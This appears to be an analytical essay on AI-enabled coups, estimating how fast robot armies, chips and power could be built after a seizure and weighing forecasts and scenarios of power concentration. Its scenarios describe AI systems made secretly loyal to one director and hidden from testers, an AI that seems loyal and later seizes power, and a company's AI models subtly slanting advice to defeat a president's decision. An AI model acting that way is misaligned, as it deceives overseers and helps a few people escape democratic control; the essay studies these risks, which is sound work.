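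They conclude that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A force of 6.8 million would therefore take at least three years from the start of the surge, even if one ruler could buy every robot. These estimates assume that human engineers and managers run everything, and they leave out robots that build other robots.

Money would be less of a problem. Unitree, the largest maker of four-legged robots, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. At $30,000 each, a plausible price for mass-produced robots, 6.8 million would cost $204 billion. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A rich state could afford such an army, but a company would find it very hard to hide the spending.

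The ruler would also need people to build the robots. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers. At the same ratio, making 6.8 million a year would take about 14 factories and 27,000 to 82,000 workers. The robots are meant to make strikes harmless, but until they could do these factory jobs themselves, a strike by the workers could stop the ruler from getting them.

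### How fast an automated economy could double

Once robots could build more robots and factories, growth would no longer depend on the supply of workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the equipment each one uses. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. If the economy reinvested everything it made, he estimates that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

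Binder's longer calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the obstacles one at a time. The results below are for an economy whose factories run day and night except for realistic maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
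| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

Consumption makes the biggest difference in the table. A dictator who did not need popular support could hold it down and grow the economy almost twice as fast as a government that let people consume part of the gains. But if people still had to run the factories, holding down their living standards would give them a reason to strike.

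These doubling times apply to a whole economy that already has the right mix of industries. The present US economy has too little machinery, which makes up 1.1 per cent of its output, compared with 17 per cent in the fastest-growing version. Binder therefore expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robots could multiply much faster, from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, because they would be a small part of the economy. So the six-year wait is probably an overestimate for a ruler with fully automated industry, though even Binder's estimate is in years.

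Some researchers consider much faster growth possible. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings, which would turn 100,000 machines into 6.8 million in about six weeks. They describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, and finally they build things atom by atom. A ruler who seized power in the first phase would still depend on workers.

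A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. It may be particularly unlikely just after a coup, when strikes, sabotage and closed ports could disrupt the economy. Binder's model also assumes a closed economy, so it omits the effects of foreign suppliers refusing to sell.

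### Chips, electricity and minerals

An army of robots needs computers to control it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a central estimate of 10¹⁵ calculations per second to match a human brain, and a server with eight chips can do about 30 times as much. Running 6.8 million robots at that level would take about 227,000 servers, or 1.8 million chips. At the prices used in the calculation, the servers would cost about $96 billion, including buildings and cooling. But the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the robots might need as few as 18,000 chips or as many as 180 million. Near the top of that range, chip plants could limit the size of the army more than robot factories do.

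A new ruler could start with the chips already in the country's data centres. Getting more is harder, because chip plants need ASML's machines. An embargo could stop the army from growing and prevent the ruler from replacing worn-out chips, but it would not switch off the existing army.

Electricity would limit economic growth much more than it would limit the size of the army. At 12 kilowatts per server and 1 kilowatt per robot, the whole force would use about 9.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine or ten large nuclear reactors. A ruler of a country as large as the United States could take that much from other users.

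Minerals matter even less, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. After several doublings of the economy, copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment to extract, but this would barely slow growth. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy powered by solar panels and batteries or by nuclear plants would double in about a year and a half, compared with ten or eleven months on fossil fuels. A ruler who only needed to arm and supply a police force would be secure long before the oil ran out. These estimates cover only physical limits, though, and a ruler under embargo could not rely on mines or refineries in hostile countries.

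### Repair and vulnerability

Robots also need maintenance. If one mechanic could look after 50 robots, 6.8 million robots would need 136,000 mechanics. A ruler who had replaced soldiers but not mechanics would still depend on a workforce considerably larger than Myanmar's police.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra describes self-sufficient AI, which would run and repair its own mines, factories, chip plants and power stations, and could keep expanding even if every human died. A new ruler could get by with much less for a few years by stockpiling spare parts, paying mechanics and buying chips abroad. But a ruler who wanted to be safe from every strike and embargo would eventually need something close to Cotra's standard, or an ally who could supply whatever was missing.

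Rebels would add to the losses from normal wear. Suppose factory output doubles every year, and rebels destroy patrol robots fast enough to halve the stock in two years if nobody replaced them. The ruler would reach 6.8 million robots only about seven months later than without these attacks. If rebels also destroyed factories at that rate, output would double only every two years, and the wait would grow from about six years to twelve. Opponents would therefore do better to attack the factories than the patrol robots.

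Data centres are another good target. The 227,000 servers could fit into ten sites, each drawing about 270 megawatts, and losing one site would stop 680,000 robots. Steckler's helicopters could still fly if the power grid failed, but an army controlled from data centres might stop within hours, once the centres' backup generators ran out of fuel. Robots that carried their own chips would make the army harder to disable, but they would be heavier and use more power, and anyone who captured one might be able to copy its software.

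### Getting by with fewer machines

A ruler might need only 782,000 machines, rather than 6.8 million, if the mix of surveillance and autonomous weapons that Roff described reduced the requirement to the level of ordinary American policing. That would take three doublings instead of six.

The size of the force also depends on what the ruler tries to do. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that hunting insurgents takes fewer troops than protecting and controlling the population. A ruler who did not care how many civilians the insurgents killed could therefore use fewer troops. But the study also finds that foreign armies fighting insurgents need more troops to coerce the population than to win its support. The same might be true of a usurper whom most people hated.

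The ruler could also keep some of the existing police and soldiers. The United States has more than two million troops, and Quinlivan's police ratio would give it about 782,000 officers today. If all the officers and half the troops obeyed the ruler, 5 million machines would complete the force. With a doubling time of one year, this would shorten the wait by only about five months, because most of the machines would arrive in the final year. The ruler would depend most on these people at the beginning, when there would be 1.8 million of them and only 100,000 machines. A counter-coup would also be easiest during those months.

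Workers, too, may stay in their jobs for pay or out of fear. AI could weaken a strike by a few thousand specialists by guiding less skilled people through a repair or a shift at a power station. It would do little against a general strike like the one in 1920, because few people would be left to guide. Threats can also fail, as they did with Myanmar's railway workers. Even if bribes and threats keep a country running until factories can supply enough robots, bargaining with workers and punishing those who refuse is still consolidation in the ordinary sense.

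### Building the force before the seizure

A group would not have to wait for robots to be built if enough already existed when it took power. By simply extending current trends, Denain and Rivière get about 75 million humanoids and 24 million four-legged robots for 2031, though they regard the humanoid figure as speculative. If businesses had already bought robots in large numbers for warehouses, farms and building sites, a usurper could take control of those instead of building 6.8 million more, perhaps through an emergency law, a software update or a secret loyalty. That could take only days. It would be harder if many companies had made the robots and their owners could switch them off. Most of the robots would also be unarmed.

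Davidson and colleagues suggest that once AI can do research on software and hardware, many of the capabilities useful for a coup might appear at around the same time. That would support the single-step claim, which requires all the substitutes for people to be ready at once. But even after a robot electrician, for example, has been designed, supplying such robots in large numbers could take a few weeks on the fastest assumptions and several years on Binder's.

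Building the machines before the coup takes as long as building them afterward. If their number doubles every year, going from 100,000 to 6.8 million takes six years either way. But if the building comes first, opponents have to interfere before the coup, as with any president who automates the state first. Steckler expects people to become more alert to the risks of AI over time, which would help opponents, but few people would see a factory that makes delivery robots as part of a plot.

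Physical production is therefore the strongest objection to the claim that speed alone merges the phases. Unless industry could double in weeks, a group that took a capital with a few hundred robots would have to spend months or years consolidating its rule while factories built more machines. The delay would not protect against a head of government, or anyone else, who took control of machines that a country had already built for other reasons. The new rulers could do without soldiers and workers from their first day in power, as long as the machines obeyed them and could be kept supplied with electricity, chips and spare parts.

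## What scenarios and forecasts assume about the phases

Records of past coups cannot show how many robots a country will own when somebody tries to take it over, or whom those robots will obey. Some people who study the problem have therefore estimated probabilities, and others have written scenarios for a takeover. Both reflect informed belief rather than observation, but they are useful because their authors have to decide which obstacles matter and when the plotters would meet them.

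### A 23 per cent chance of control by a few people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought the first assumption 90 per cent likely and then gave the second even odds would put the chance that both hold and a few people take control at about 10 per cent. To get the total chance of a few people taking control, they would have to add the chance that it happens without superintelligence, or with AI that is less than fully reliable.

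The assumption about alignment matters more for the three phases, because it rules out one danger a new ruler would face. Davidson and colleagues do not make this assumption. They think people might attempt a coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and that it might well succeed for a while before the AI seized power for itself. The plotters would then have seized power without becoming entrenched. The 23 per cent figure excludes these cases.

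Controlling humanity's future is also a stricter standard than entrenchment in one state. A dictator of a medium-sized country would not count even if nobody could remove him, and neither would a junta of 30 people who ruled the world. A group of 24 who ruled the world would count even if its members kept overthrowing one another. Autocratic regimes since 1946 have often survived the fall of their leaders.

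nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Small errors can add up in a model of that kind. Suppose a route to power needs four things to go right, each with an independent 60 per cent chance. The route then succeeds 13 per cent of the time. If the chances are 50 per cent each, it succeeds 6 per cent of the time, and if they are 70 per cent, 24 per cent of the time.

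### Obstacles before and after the seizure

Most of the 23 per cent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leaders of an AI company account for about 8 per cent, and all other routes for about 15 per cent.

Company leaders score low mainly because nonplus thinks their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. They would face this obstacle before the seizure. The US export order of June 2026 is good evidence that governments have the means, but it is less clear that they can see the danger. If officials do not know what the companies' unreleased models can do, 8 per cent may be too low.

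In an autocracy, the ruler already commands the police and the ministries, so he has seized power and may have consolidated much of it. The remaining obstacle to controlling the world's future is other countries, which have advanced AI and in some cases nuclear weapons. If the autocracy were China, where the Communist Party took power in 1949, that control would come at least eight decades after the seizure. This route could end in permanent rule by a few people without supporting the claim that AI merges the phases into one step.

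An alliance between a president and an AI company makes the seizure easier for both. The company no longer has to hide from the government, and the president gets the best AI and people who know how to use it. Courts, legislators and army officers could still object while they had the power to do so. After the seizure, the partners would have to worry about each other, like the two company founders in the earlier example. They would also have to deal with foreign states before they could control the future beyond their own country.

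The overall figure does not show how much of the difficulty comes before the seizure and how much after. Suppose a small group had a 25 per cent chance of seizing power in a leading country, a 95 per cent chance of then consolidating it, and a 97 per cent chance of going on to control the future. The overall chance would be 23 per cent, the same as if the three chances were 60, 70 and 55 per cent. In the first case, 92 per cent of successful seizures would become permanent, and the single-step claim would be at least roughly right. In the second, more than 60 per cent would eventually fail. To test the claim, forecasters would have to estimate separately how likely a new ruler is to fall after a successful seizure, and how long that danger lasts.

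### Three stories about how it might happen

Davidson and colleagues illustrate their three risk factors with a story about Dr Nathan Reeves. In 2030 the US government merges all frontier AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, and puts Reeves in charge. He develops AI that can improve itself and gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As the project approaches superintelligence, he fears that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers cannot detect this loyalty, and the armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. He declares himself head of state, and military leaders are unable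 to countermand the machines.

Reeves would be much stronger than most coup leaders. Project Prometheus has no domestic rival with comparable AI, and his control of the military's networks would make it hard for loyal officers to coordinate. But the story ends with a surrounded building and an announcement, and Wolfgang Kapp got that far in 1920 before his coup failed. Davidson and colleagues do not describe who runs the ministries the next morning, whether the state governors obey, or what the remaining human soldiers do. The foreign power also remains, and it now faces a country whose government has just fallen.

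Three shorter scenarios in the same paper end before anyone has seized power. In one, a popular president orders AI into every part of the executive branch, with minimal checks on whether its instructions are legal. Some officials resign in protest, the president replaces human staff with loyal AI, and the courts allow this under pressure. By then the president has consolidated a good deal of power but has not yet openly broken with the constitution.

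Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* tells a longer story about a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists and starts to improve very quickly. Competitors, including some in China, reach the same stage within months. The US government responds by placing all American AI development under a nine-member council of officials and executives. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

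By 2032 most federal tax revenue comes from AI companies, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. A merger between Apex and another company, Paradox AI, would give the combined firm 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI, and the president proposes to block it. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems and subtly favour the company, predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked. The president's proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take over the council by force and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't need to, because their AI already steers every major decision in their favour.

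Apex overcomes the obstacle that nonplus considers most important for company leaders. The government can see that Apex is becoming powerful, and the president tries to act, but Apex provides the advice on what would happen next. Independent advice might have changed the outcome in 2032, three years before the executives' position was secure.

The international part of the story is less convincing. Competitors abroad are only months behind in 2029, yet by 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. Hadshar does not explain what became of their AI. If the United States started with a quarter of world output, this growth would bring it to half, still short of the majority it would need to outgrow the rest of the world. That share would make a country extremely strong, but it would not obviously let its rulers dictate terms to nuclear-armed states. Hadshar does call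 the story very stylised.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives details, but no dates, for the future in which elections continue but a small group makes the decisions. The candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins, and people accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes. This scenario depends on voters staying content and the oligarchs not turning on one another, and it is not obvious why either should last.

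| Story | Seizure | Consolidation | Entrenchment | Main step left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves | All at once, in or after 2030 | Begins before the seizure, as the army installs his machines; the rest is missing | Not described | How holding the White House becomes control of the country |
| Apex AI | None | 2029 to 2035 | By 2035 | Why foreign rivals a few months behind in 2029 fall so far back |
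| The oligarchs | None | Gradual, with no dates | No date | Why neither the voters nor the oligarchs' own partners remove them |

Seizure, consolidation and entrenchment do not happen together in any of the three scenarios. Reeves appears to take power in a single step only because the story ends there. In the other two, a small group never seizes power openly but becomes very hard to remove. A coup by Apex's executives in 2035 would look like a single step, but it would come after six years in which others could have stopped them.

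Hadshar writes that a power grab could come early, with "a long path" between taking over one institution and making all the important decisions, or could be the last step, if power had already become very concentrated. Qureshi summarises Hadshar's view that three dynamics reinforce one another: people who lose their economic importance find it harder to resist, people who cannot tell what is happening do not try, and both make power grabs easier. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which dynamic matters most. If it is the power grab, the seizure probably comes first and the new rulers still have to consolidate, but if it is wealth or control of information, much of the consolidation comes before the seizure.

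### When the AI and the machines would be ready

Forecasts of when AI will be good enough differ by about twenty years. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in a podcast interview that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026). Hadshar cites leading AI researchers who gave even odds that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but notes that many people expect this much sooner.

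Christiano also puts the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. This figure cannot be added to nonplus's 23 per cent to get a total risk, because Christiano means AI that people fail to control, while nonplus assumes that they succeed in controlling it.

Superintelligence in late 2027 would probably arrive years before factories could supply the robots needed to police a large country. A group that used it immediately might seize a capital city, but would then need human workers until factories had built enough robots. If full automation came only in 2047, businesses and armies might already own enough robots, and someone who gained control of them could skip more of the consolidation.

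The date of a coup therefore matters as much as its probability. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson estimated the risk separately for the next 5 years and the next 30. Two estimates are more useful here than one for the whole century, because people attempting a coup in the first five years would probably have far fewer machines to take over than people attempting one in the 2050s.

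Early superintelligence might not stay with one group either. Christiano told Patel that if developers built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that it would leak or be stolen. A usurper who relied on exclusive access could then face opponents running copies of the same model. Those opponents might have fewer chips, but the model would be good enough to help them attack an automated army's software.

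### How much weight the estimates can bear

These authors did not reach their views independently. Hadshar wrote the Apex story, described the oligarchs, and helped write the paper that contains the Reeves story. She and Davidson both work at Forethought, whose newsletter published nonplus's post. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* lists similar dangers, but according to a note at the end, it is largely based on the paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. The authors' agreement therefore doesn't rule out that they have all overlooked the same obstacle, such as the time it takes to build robots.

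Kulveit and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI could lead to a loss of human control without anybody coordinating to gain power. They contrast this with the fairly sudden loss of control that stories about AI risk usually describe. Companies and governments would come under pressure to replace people with AI, and those that refused would lose out to those that did not. Attempts to protect people in one area could fail because of pressure from another. For example, voters might want the state to protect jobs, while companies that had replaced their workers used the profits to influence both the state and public opinion.

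Kulveit and colleagues think this could become effectively irreversible. It would be permanent, like entrenchment, but there might be no rulers to entrench, because institutions could keep competing without any small group in charge. Like the Forethought authors, they rely on the important assumption that AI will become a better choice than people for almost every job. If that were wrong for soldiers or electricians, both accounts would be in doubt.

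Forecasters normally begin by asking how often similar events have happened. They can use the record of past coups for a seizure and the years after it, but they have no precedent for control of humanity's future. None of the Cline Center's 472 successful coups since 1945 gave anyone control of the world. If AI-enabled coups were like past ones, that record would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of successful ones would do so. But people disagree about whether AI makes coups different, and this estimate can't resolve that disagreement because it assumes they are alike.

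Another weakness of stories is that details make them feel more likely, although every added detail makes the exact sequence of events less likely. The chance that a project director takes power exactly as Reeves does is tiny, but there are many other ways for a few people to take power, and their chances add up. Listing routes and giving each a probability, as nonplus does, handles this better than any single story. The total can still be too low if the list leaves out an important route, or too high if two entries describe the same events. For example, a president who backs an AI company in return for its help, and later uses that help to rule as an autocrat, could easily be counted under two headings.
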